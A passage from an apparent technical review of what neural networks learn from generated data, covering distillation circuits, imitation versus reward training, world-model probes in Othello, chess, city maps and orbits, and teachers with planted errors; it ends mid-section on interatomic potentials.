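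A formal proof is the extreme case. One model could discover a proof by trying many approaches while another recalls it from its training data, and a proof checker would accept the same file from both. The checker tests only the proof and would also accept it if a person had written it, so its verdict gives no information about the activations of the model that produced the proof.

### What inspection can settle

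Researchers who can record and change a model's internal activity can answer some questions that they could not answer from its outputs alone. In modular addition, for example, they can rule out a pure clock by checking how the logits respond to small changes in the two inputs. If both inputs always have the same effect, the network cannot be multiplying them as a clock does.

He and colleagues built an exact case of this kind. One of their networks had feedback between its units, and the other passed signals along a one-way chain. At the chosen delay, both networks produced each output with the same probability for a given input, so no number of input–output trials at that delay could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit was expected to give 20-to-1 odds in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units was expected to do so after about four trials.

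Recording is sometimes not enough to tell networks apart. In another of their networks, with two unrecorded units, the recordings depended only on the product of those units' reliability scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both pairs multiply to 0.32. Setting one of the unrecorded units directly, even once, distinguishes such cases in principle, but a real experiment needs repeated trials because of noise.

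Inspection works best on narrow claims. He et al. tested claims of the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry the answer" on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220 of 223 with an error rate of at most 5 percent per claim, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. To show that no smaller set was enough, they had to rule out every alternative, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions for all pairs of heads in a model. They combined the two kinds of claim to establish that a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads to recall a country's capital, while related models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three. All three models answer at least 99.9 percent of these questions correctly. The counts don't show what the heads compute, and results from Méloux et al. suggest that more than one description of that computation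 may pass every test.

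## Measured changes inside models: teacher imitation and verifier reward

Interpretability researchers have compared student models with their teachers, and models before and after reward training. All the language models in these studies had learned from human text, either directly or through the base model they started from. The measurements therefore show how imitation and reward change representations a model already has, but not which representations a student would form from synthetic data alone.

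### What DistilGPT2 kept of GPT-2

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) with its student DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million). Both models had to continue a number sequence scattered among other words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2"). The score was the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given. It averaged 6.1 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student, so the teacher gave the correct number about 450 times the probability of the last number given, and the student about 43 times.

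The researchers looked for each model's circuit among its attention heads and its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They replaced each component's activity with its average over corrupted sequences and kept the component in the circuit if the score fell by at least 20 percent. Both models retained about 80 percent of their score with everything outside the circuit disabled. When only the circuit was disabled, both gave the wrong number slightly more probability than the right one.

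The student has counterparts for three of the teacher's four important heads, but depends on them more:

| What the attention head does | Teacher's score without it | Student's score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Links each number to earlier ones | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the final token | −42% | −73% |
| Finds the next number | −35% | −78% |
| Tracks the previous number | −28% | No counterpart |

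Two of the teacher's feed-forward blocks, which work out the next number, correspond to a single block in the student. Another block in the teacher slightly favors repeating the last number, and the student has no similar block. The head that finds the next number is easier to describe in the student. In the teacher, its top five outputs include the next number 87 percent of the time and the last number 59 percent of the time. In the student, they include the next number 97 percent of the time and the last number 4 percent of the time.

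Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the study with BERT and DistilBERT, which read text in both directions, and with Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-billion-parameter student, Minitron. In every pair, removing one component at a time damaged the student more than the teacher. The average loss was 3.1 percent in the teacher and 12.2 percent in the student for GPT-2, 6.3 and 16.9 percent for BERT, and 0.8 and 2.2 percent for Llama. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so spreading the same work over fewer components should double the average loss. The measured increases are larger, though the averages are imprecise.

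The BERT pair also shows that comparing models by their activity alone can mislead. Activity in the last feed-forward block was very similar in teacher and student, with a cosine of 0.93, but removing the block lowered the teacher's score by 77 percent and the student's by only 5 percent.

Unlike a student trained on synthetic text, these students are smaller than their teachers and learned from the teachers' probabilities rather than from sampled text. DistilGPT2 learned to match its teacher's probabilities on human web pages and to predict the pages directly.

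Some of the resemblance may also come from copied weights. Minitron began as a pruned copy of its teacher. DistilGPT2 may also have started with copied layers, since the three matching heads have the same numbers within their layers in DistilGPT2 and its teacher. With 12 heads per layer, this would happen by chance about one time in 1,700. If DistilGPT2 did start with copied layers, the fourth head may be missing because the developers never copied its layer, rather than because distillation removed it.

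Students can also differ from a teacher of the same size. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2023), Wu, Lubana and colleagues trained image classifiers to match the outputs of a teacher with the same architecture. Each image could contain a photograph, a picture of clothing and a patch of random pixels whose position revealed the label. When the patch was available to both models, the student learned to rely on it and ignore the photograph, as the teacher had. When clothing appeared alongside the patch only in the student's data, the student could also learn to use the clothing, even though the teacher had not and the student was trained only to match the teacher's outputs.

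### Training a student on its teacher's components

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) measures what output matching leaves out by supplying it separately, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The models read which object was in each box and then had to name the contents of one box. Earlier research had identified a circuit for this task.

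Wadhwa and colleagues paired student heads with teacher heads whose removal had similar effects on accuracy. They then minimised

L = L(task) + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

where L(task) is the cross-entropy on the teacher's answers, the sum runs over the paired heads, and λ sets the weight of the internal match. For the smaller student, they compared this method with training on the answers alone:

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Answers and paired heads |
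|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of the heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Training on answers alone raised this student's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.73 when only the circuit's heads could change, and to 0.75 when all parameters could. The student got better at the task, but its heads became only slightly more like the teacher's. This fits the theorem that models with similar outputs can have different representations, although the teacher was still well ahead at 0.85. Training the student to match the teacher's internals as well raised accuracy to 0.77.

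The jump in CKA is expected because the training objective directly rewarded it. The other two measures are better evidence that the teacher's mechanism passed to the student. The pairing of heads is less reliable, because two heads can be equally important but have different functions. Some of the low similarity after ordinary distillation may therefore come from poor pairs. When heads were paired at random, the larger student's accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.63.

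### Written solutions and rewards on the same problems

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) notes that interpretability studies rarely compare training objectives. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) is an exception. In it, Park, Jeong and Kang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate written solutions. The other was trained with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and made 16 attempts at each problem.

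Every 100 steps, Park and colleagues extracted a circuit for competition problems and noted which of its attention heads were not in the original model's circuit. Imitation added 34 heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half of these appeared within the first 100 steps, and most were still there at the end. Reward training added 19 heads, which entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and the final set was small.

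Park and colleagues conclude that imitation builds new pathways while reward training searches among existing ones. Several features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The learning rate was 40 times higher for imitation, which could itself produce larger and more lasting changes. A head counts as new once its connections pass a cutoff, so a small change in strength can make an existing head count as new. The extraction method also compares the original model's openings with the trained model's more conversational ones, so some heads may reflect the new style rather than the reasoning. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Llama model, reward training also added many heads, making its effect more like that of imitation.

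They tested whether models need the new heads by setting the output of five to ten of them to zero. The largest test used two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. The scores are percentages on two mathematics competitions:

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New after distillation | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
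| Only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a general-knowledge circuit | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the new heads lowered both scores, but removing old ones hurt the AMC score more. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the new heads raised three of the four scores, and Park and colleagues suggest that some new heads confuse the model. The AIME 2024 score rose from 40.0 to 53.3, but that is a difference of only four problems out of 30, and removing either of the other sets of heads also raised it. A head's appearance in the circuit therefore doesn't show that the model needs it for reasoning.

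Removing a few of the heads that imitation training added to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's extracted circuit lowered the model's score on a broader mathematics test from 56.0 to 0.1, so these heads seemed far more important. However, 56.0 is the original model's score. If Park and colleagues removed the heads from the original model, it already depended on them before imitation training, and they were new only to the extracted circuit.

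The results for heads from reward training are also hard to interpret. For one set, halving the heads' activity and increasing it by 30 percent both lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3, and both raised the score on the broader test. Setting a head to zero is also a harsh intervention, because it removes the head's constant contribution along with whatever it computes for the specific problem. A pilot replaced the heads' activity with its average instead, and this did about the same damage for new heads as for old ones.

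### Features before and after training

Comparing features avoids some of these problems, because one feature can involve many heads. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two Qwen base models by imitation and by reward on identical data. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activity of two models with one shared set of features. Each feature k has a vector in the base model and another in the trained model, and the ratio

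r = ‖w(trained, k)‖ / (‖w(base, k)‖ + ‖w(trained, k)‖)

shows where it belongs. Here ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values in the vector. A ratio of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, and 1 means that only the trained model has it. A feature with length 1 in the base model and 3 in the trained model scores 0.75.

Most features had ratios near 0.5 after either kind of training, as expected for models with a common starting point. Imitation quickly added many specialised features, which then changed little. Reward training made smaller changes that continued throughout, and it preserved more of the base model's representations. It also preserved more ability outside mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 percent on a common-sense test before training, 30.1 percent after imitation and 76.1 percent after reward training. These results, from a different method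 and larger models, support the broad contrast that Park and colleagues drew.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features through reward training. They fitted one autoencoder to the pooled activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its later checkpoints, then kept it fixed, because separate autoencoders for each stage would number their features arbitrarily. The largest change in a feature's average activity was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, which is close to the output. About ten features accounted for most of the change, and they changed gradually. Such gradual changes could also make attention heads cross a cutoff one after another, as in the circuits of Park and colleagues.

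The features that grew stronger mostly respond to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that weakened respond to things like the objects and units in a problem. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's activity, it behaved much like the trained one:

| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format |
|---|---|---|
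| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Original with strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers where the verifier checks for them. The differences in the last column are within the margin of error. Over another 2,000 steps, accuracy with answers counted in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics somewhat.

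Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing formatting features changed it by less than one point. Adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained from reward training. These features became less active as the original model wrote an answer, but stayed active in the trained model. Reward training may have prolonged a computation that the model could already begin, which would fit the view that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

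However, the autoencoder left about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and that half could contain something new. Removing features gave clear results only in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although similar formatting features grew stronger in the models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

### Whether existing tools keep working

Researchers could still fit new probes, trace new circuits and train new autoencoders on the trained models, but a tool fitted before training is less dependable afterwards. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a separate copy of the small model Gemma 3 1B to imitate example answers for each of four tasks, then read the copies' activity through autoencoders that Google had fitted to the original model. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the raw activity in a late layer still had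 a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original model's, but the autoencoder's readings had a cosine similarity of only 0.56. For grade-school mathematics, the figures were 0.97 and 0.71.

Both can be true because large, stable components dominate a raw comparison. Suppose a model encodes a sentence as (10, 1), where the second number indicates whether the sentence is true. If training changes this to (10, −1), the cosine is still 0.98, although the encoded truth value has reversed. Chopra takes the lower figures as evidence that the model's concepts changed. They could also mean that the old features no longer describe the model well, as happened when Gupte and colleagues trained models on the models' own output.

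Tools fitted to a model before training might stay more accurate after reward training than after imitation, since reward training changes fewer features, but these studies don't test that directly. The share that Du and colleagues' autoencoder left unexplained rose only from 52 to 54 percent during training, but they had fitted it to the later checkpoints as well as the original. A fair test would fit an autoencoder to a base model alone, then apply it to two copies that had improved by the same amount, one trained by imitation and one by reward.

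A circuit diagram made before further training can also mislead, even if it is still accurate. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several studies in which later training mostly reused what the pretrained model already contained. In one, fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects. In another, preference training left an ability in place but made the model bypass it. A probe would still detect such an ability even if the model no longer used it.

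## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are known

Researchers train small networks from scratch on data from an artificial world, such as a board game or a map, so that they can control everything the network learns from. Such an experiment can separate learning the world from learning the data generator only if the researchers know the world completely, know how the generator departs from it, and have a measurement that gives different results depending on which of the two the network has learned. In most of the experiments so far, the generator produced accurate data but covered only part of the world.

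### Othello as the first test world

The method began with Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2023. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it encloses a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network has 25 million parameters, learned only from lists of random legal moves, and makes legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. Memorised games do not explain this accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on games whose opening move never appeared in training, which make up a quarter of all possible games.

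The network also carries information about the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that linear probes on the network's activity can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. The probes can also separate three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to enclose any discs, and moving out of turn.

The generator in this experiment picks each legal move with equal probability, so its output depends only on the rules. A network that learned the generator perfectly would also have learned exactly which moves are legal, so the experiment cannot distinguish learning the generator from learning the rules.

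Experiments in small worlds with known rules can show how much of the world a network learns. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have recovered only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

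### Seven views of one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, kept the world fixed and varied the generator. The world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Seven programs generated questions about it: the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle formed by three, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside a group of others, and whether two line segments cross. The training data identified cities only by random numbers and included the answers but no coordinates.

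On this map a city's coordinates are ten times its longitude and latitude, so Lyon is at about (48, 458) and Geneva at about (61, 462). The answer to a question about the distance between them is √(13² + 4²), or about 14. One answer gives little information about where either city is, but a million such answers are enough to determine the shape of the map.

Park first trained a separate small transformer on each task, and the resulting representations had very different shapes. Distance questions produced thread-like structures, angle questions produced a smooth surface, compass questions produced separate clusters, and questions about which cities lie inside a group produced a diffuse cloud. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these representations, so a probe can find the same map in networks that otherwise organise the cities quite differently.

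Training on more tasks made the networks more alike. Park compared networks that had no task in common, for example one trained on distances and areas and another on angles and compass directions. When each network was trained on two or three tasks, the average CKA between them was about 0.85 in the later layers. Networks trained on single tasks scored much lower, even though nearly all performed their tasks accurately. All the networks had the same architecture, so architecture alone does not explain the increase. This is the clearest controlled evidence for Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that training on many tasks pushes models toward similar representations.

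A network trained only on the crossing task learned nothing, but one trained on crossing together with any other task succeeded. Park suggests that the other task supplies a map that the network can use for crossing.

Similar representations did not guarantee that the networks could learn new facts in the same way. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and taught them to a network that had already learned all seven tasks. After training on angle questions about Atlantis, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks too. After training on distance questions instead, it could use them only for distances.

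Distance questions even made training on other questions less effective. Park expected training on two tasks together to work at least as well as the better of the two alone, but pairs that included distance did worse. After training on pairs with distance, a probe fitted on the real cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as after training on pairs without it. A network that had seen Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other region, so the ocean location did not cause the errors. Networks trained only on distance had also resembled the other single-task networks least, but Park treats this as a correlation and does not identify the mechanism.

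This suggests that what a student model learns depends on how its teacher presents new facts, as well as on whether they are true. Two synthetic corpora could contain the same correct information about a new city, but only one might lead the student to add the city to its existing map.

All seven generators produced accurate data from the same coordinates, so the map that Park's networks converged on matched both the world and those coordinates. If Park had entered the wrong coordinates for Lyon, all seven generators would have used them, and the networks would presumably have converged on the wrong position too.

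### Legal moves and good moves in chess

In recorded chess games, the data generator differs from the rules in a known way, because players choose good moves from among the legal ones. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three of the sets contained random legal games. The other three contained high-quality games from a database, games by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess, respectively.

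On test games, the networks trained on the largest sets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity wanted to know whether the networks were sound, meaning they would choose a legal move after every possible legal game. Checking every game is impossible, so they wrote adversaries, programs that search for a counterexample.

The adversary plays White and always moves legally. For each move a available to it, the strongest version calculates

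f(a) = max M(b | game so far, a)

where M is the probability that the network gives to a reply b, and the maximum runs over all illegal replies. The adversary plays the move with the highest f. In other words, it looks one move ahead for the position in which the network is most tempted to break the rules. The attack succeeds if the network's most likely reply is illegal at any point in the game.

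The network trained on human games by ordinary next-token prediction initially seemed fairly robust. Balogh and Jelasity then started the games from random legal openings, which people would hardly ever play:

| Opening | Games lost to the strongest attack | Games with an illegal reply when White moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | just under 40% | 11% |
| 20 random moves | 67% | 24% |
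| 40 random moves | 79% | 36% |
| 60 random moves | 86% | 50% |

If 99.75 percent of the network's moves are legal, we would expect an illegal move in about 12 percent of games with 50 replies. That estimate is close to the result for familiar openings against a random opponent, but it is far too low for unfamiliar openings, even when nobody is trying to trick the network.

Next-move data make this failure likely because they do not distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and good players nearly always choose one of three. The other 27 will appear in the data about as rarely as moves that break the rules. A network that gives both kinds almost no probability predicts the games very well, but it has learned little about which moves are legal when no familiar good move is available. Games between strong players can therefore provide less information about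 the rules than games of random moves, which eventually include every kind of legal move.

The network trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games still lost to the strongest attack in 97 percent of games, even from openings in its training set. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the human-game network looked better because its tendency to play good moves kept games in positions like those it was trained on. When they made the networks choose among their four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, the attack succeeded in 96 percent of games against the random-game network, 79 percent against the Stockfish network and 65 percent against the human-game network.

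Another training objective gave the network the full set of legal moves as its target, which removed the ambiguity. The networks trained this way were not sound either, and many of those trained on large datasets became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Chess has no such limit, so these networks had learned a property of the data.

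These failures show that near-perfect scores on data from the same generator are poor evidence that a network has learned the world's rules. They do not show that the networks learned only the players' habits. The networks could have learned most of the rules and still failed in unusual positions because they saw few of them in training.

### Boards that a probe can read but not change

Balogh and Jelasity also fitted linear probes to decode the piece on each square, then built an adversary that chose moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible. If the network used that board to choose its own moves, the adversary should have caused many illegal ones, but it was often less effective than random play. Against the human-game network, after 60 random opening moves, it succeeded in 25 percent of games, half as often as a random opponent.

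When the attack succeeded against this network, only 19 percent of the illegal replies would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. In the other cases, the decoded board was accurate enough to rule out the move. Training the network and the probe together made little difference to soundness. The network evidently contained the information about the board, but the part that chose the moves did not make full use of it.

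Balogh and Jelasity also report that the gradients for predicting the board and for predicting the move were almost perpendicular. This is weaker evidence, because the digit classifiers of Kitkana and Arora passed on a skill through gradients that were just as close to perpendicular. The probes were also applied only to the last layer, where a network may have finished using the board. By contrast, *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes experiments by Karvonen in 2024 in which changing a chess network's internal representation of the board led to moves that were legal on the changed board.

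Brodjian and colleagues asked which properties of the training data make such edits work. They trained the same architecture on ordinary Othello and on three simpler versions. One version let players place a disc next to any of their own, another removed the flipping of enclosed discs, and the third made both changes. They then changed the colour of one disc in each network's internal board and checked the network's next prediction against the legal moves on the edited board.

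Probes could read the board in every network, but each simplification made the edits less effective. This is easy to explain at one extreme, where the usual placement rule is kept without flipping. Every game then fills the same chequered pattern, so a disc's colour depends only on its square and the network does not need to store it separately. Edits also became much less effective when flipping remained but the placement rule was simpler, which is harder to explain because the next move still depended on the whole board.

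A network may still use a state when an attempt to edit that state fails. In a second world, with two moving discs, Brodjian and colleagues could not control the network along the directions that their probes had found for the discs' continuous positions. They succeeded when they trained a separate map from the true state to the network's activity and used it to overwrite one layer. So whether a probe that reads Lyon's position from a student model also gives researchers a way to change that position in the model depends partly on what the teacher's text required the student to track.

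### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits offer a world with a simple law behind it. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which is

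F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already used Newton's law internally should need few examples to learn this. The transformer's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues had a program search for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all of them meaningless. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not even depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

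The simulator followed Newton's law exactly, so the data were not the problem. The network had found another way to predict the simulator's output. As with modular addition, the data allowed more than one solution, but here one of the possible solutions is a law of nature.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together. A linear probe on those tokens recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a network cannot calculate an inverse-square force without an accurate distance.

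Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, on simpler data with one planet and one sun, and added noise to the inputs to keep errors from accumulating. They then varied how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given two positions in an orbit, the network appears to calculate forces, as Newton did. When given 100, it appears to fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, and its long-range predictions are more accurate. Both descriptions of the orbit are correct and understandable to people, but only the force law would still apply to a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway through its orbit.

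These scores show what a probe can decode, but Liu and colleagues did not change the networks' activity to test whether the networks use that information. An R² of 0.9 for the other description also means that a network may mix the two. Still, the experiment shows that networks trained on data from a single truthful generator can form different internal models, and that a longer context improved prediction while moving the network away from the law that generated the data.

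### Students that outplay their sources

A model trained on error-prone data can outperform the generator that produced it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters on human chess games from Lichess, limiting each network to games by players below a certain rating. They measured the networks' ratings in 300 games against Stockfish. The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500 when they nearly always played their most likely move, though elsewhere the paper puts the first network at about 1,450. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players.

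Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Training on k players who appear equally often leads the network toward the average of their move distributions,

f = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / k

If the model samples from this average at temperature 1, its expected reward is the average of the players' rewards, so it cannot beat the best player, but it can at a low temperature.

Suppose every position has ten legal moves, one of which is best. One player always finds the best move in openings and plays randomly in endgames, and another does the reverse. If half of the positions are openings, each player finds the best move 55 percent of the time. In every position, the average of the two players gives the best move a probability of 55 percent and each other move 5 percent. A network that learns this average is no better than either player when it samples at temperature 1, but it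 plays perfectly if it always takes the most likely move.

The real improvement was much smaller, and it was concentrated in certain positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the 1,000-rated network's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of the network's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent. This fits the idea that weak players often move reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

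The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1,500 varied less than those of weaker players, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the third network did not improve on its sources. Three networks are too few to establish that explanation, but *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes a similar limit in distillation, where more data does not remove a teacher's systematic errors.

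The chess networks therefore came closer to good chess than any of their sources, without a verifier. But they still learned the crowd's distribution, including its blunders, which returned whenever the researchers raised the temperature. The method needs sources whose errors are less correlated than those of language models, so a student trained on several language models may gain less from combining their outputs.

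### Planted errors in the training data

A more decisive experiment would start with a teacher that has known false beliefs, train students on its output with and without a verifier, and then check whether the students' internal representations match the teacher or the world. Several studies from 2026 carry out parts of this experiment.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, planted errors directly in a corpus. A program wrote 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured

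share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(all possible false solutions))

A network that only reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score 50 percent. The measure adds up all the false solutions, which matters because a network may spread its remaining probability over many random errors. The correct solution is then much more probable than any one error, even though the network does not favor correct solutions over false ones overall.

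With random errors, the share was 59.0 percent in a network with 86 million parameters. With the consistent false rules it was 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Results were similar in larger networks, with up to 3 billion parameters, where the share was about 55 to 57 percent for random errors and about 50 percent for consistent ones. When the 86-million-parameter network wrote its own answers, it was right 52.8 percent of the time after training on random errors and 35.5 percent after training on consistent ones.

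This supports the expectation that consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, but it does not confirm the explanation that networks tend to learn whatever takes less memory to store. Krestnikov varied the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, and more complicated rules did not shift more probability to the correct solution. One very simple false rule even shifted some, giving the correct solution a share of 55.6 percent. How predictable the errors were seemed to matter more. When a single visible digit determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct solution's share fell to between 43 and 45 percent.

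Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teacher models to make a specific error. The task was to score eight items, but a fifth of the lists in each teacher's training data stopped after the seventh. The teachers then made this mistake in 19 to 22 percent of their outputs. The student models almost never made it at first, but after fine-tuning on the teachers' text, they made it about as often as their teachers.

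The result was different when the students wrote the text and the teachers graded each token, as in the last stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Let q be the teacher's probability of making the mistake at some point and p the student's. Moving the student directly toward the teacher's choices (the forward form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence) changes the log odds of the mistake at a rate proportional to

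q − p

The reverse form, which scores the tokens that the student chose, gives

p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

where logit p = log [p / (1 − p)]. For q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the first expression is about 0.2 and the second about 0.004. A mistake that the student hardly ever makes thus gets very little reinforcement under the reverse form. In the experiments, the forward form raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 points within 42 steps, and the reverse form by less than 0.05 points. This was often only a delay, since three of eight runs with one student picked up the mistake when training lasted five times as long. With this student, the mistake also failed to appear when the researchers looked only at its most likely output.

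Both studies score what the networks write. A theoretical analysis, *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), makes explicit why a student needs two scores, one against its teacher and one against the truth. For squared errors, with s, t and w as the values given by the student, the teacher and the world, the difference between the scores is

(w − s)² − (t − s)² = (w − t)² + 2(w − t)(t − s)

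If the bridge in Lyon opened in 1889, the teacher's answer is 1898 and the student's answer is 1895, then the student's squared error is 36 relative to the true date and 9 relative to the teacher's answer.

Researchers could use Park's map to make the missing internal measurement. They could move 500 cities to false positions, train a teacher on questions about the altered map, and then train students with different random initial weights on the teacher's answers. A probe fitted on the unmoved cities would show where each student places the moved ones. Park used the same method to find where the networks had placed Atlantis. If every student places a moved city such as Lyon at its false position, the students have converged on the teacher. Training a second group of students on a teacher with different cities moved would show whether the error comes from the teacher or the architecture.

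Suppose the experiment added a verifier that knows the true map, and the teacher answered every question exactly as the false map dictates. The verifier would keep an answer about Lyon only if both maps gave the same one. A distance would survive only if the other city were about equally far from both positions of Lyon, and a compass direction only if it were the same from both. Every surviving answer would therefore be compatible with both positions, and the student could learn the difference only from which questions were missing. A fair test would need a third group of students that make their own attempts and receive a reward for correct ones, because they can try answers that the teacher never gives.

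A student that also trains on accurate data might keep both maps. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on games from two versions of Othello with conflicting rules. The networks largely shared one board representation between the games. Probes fitted on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes, and the representations differed mainly where the rules disagreed. A mechanism in the middle layers identified the game, and changing it changed which rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both. Similarly, a student of an accurate source and a mistaken teacher could store most cities once and switch between two positions for Lyon. Researchers would therefore have to apply the probe to text in the style of each source.

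Such a student might even represent which answers are false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a small transformer, trained on synthetic data, that first memorised its examples and later developed a linear direction separating true statements from false ones. A probe for this direction, applied to the altered map, could show whether a student that repeats its teacher's error about Lyon also represents it as false. If the student learned only from the teacher's answers, nothing in its training would lead it to do so.

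## Models of matter trained on simulated data

Chemistry and materials science offer a natural experiment on generated data at a far larger scale than board games and invented maps. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one from their types and positions. It learns from simulations because no laboratory can measure the force on every atom in millions of arrangements. Researchers can compare a trained potential with both its data generator and the world, because the simulation method's errors are partly known and laboratories can measure many properties that follow from the energies, such as density.

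### The simulator and its known errors

Calculating the energy exactly would require treating all the electrons together, which soon takes too much computation as the number of atoms grows. Density functional theory (DFT) instead calculates the energy from the density of electrons at each point in space. One part of the energy, which comes from quantum-mechanical interactions between electrons, has no known exact formula based on that density, so physicists use approximations called functionals.

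Most training data for materials come from a functional called PBE. Kaplan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* that PBE tends to underestimate the strength of weaker bonds, such as the van der Waals attraction between neutral molecules. A newer functional, r²SCAN, describes these bonds better but takes several times as much computation. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) cite a test on the formation energies of 987 compounds in *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*. The average error was 194 meV per atom for PBE and 84 meV per atom for SCAN, the predecessor of r²SCAN. Errors are usually smaller for reactions that involve only solids.

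A potential splits the energy into one contribution per atom:

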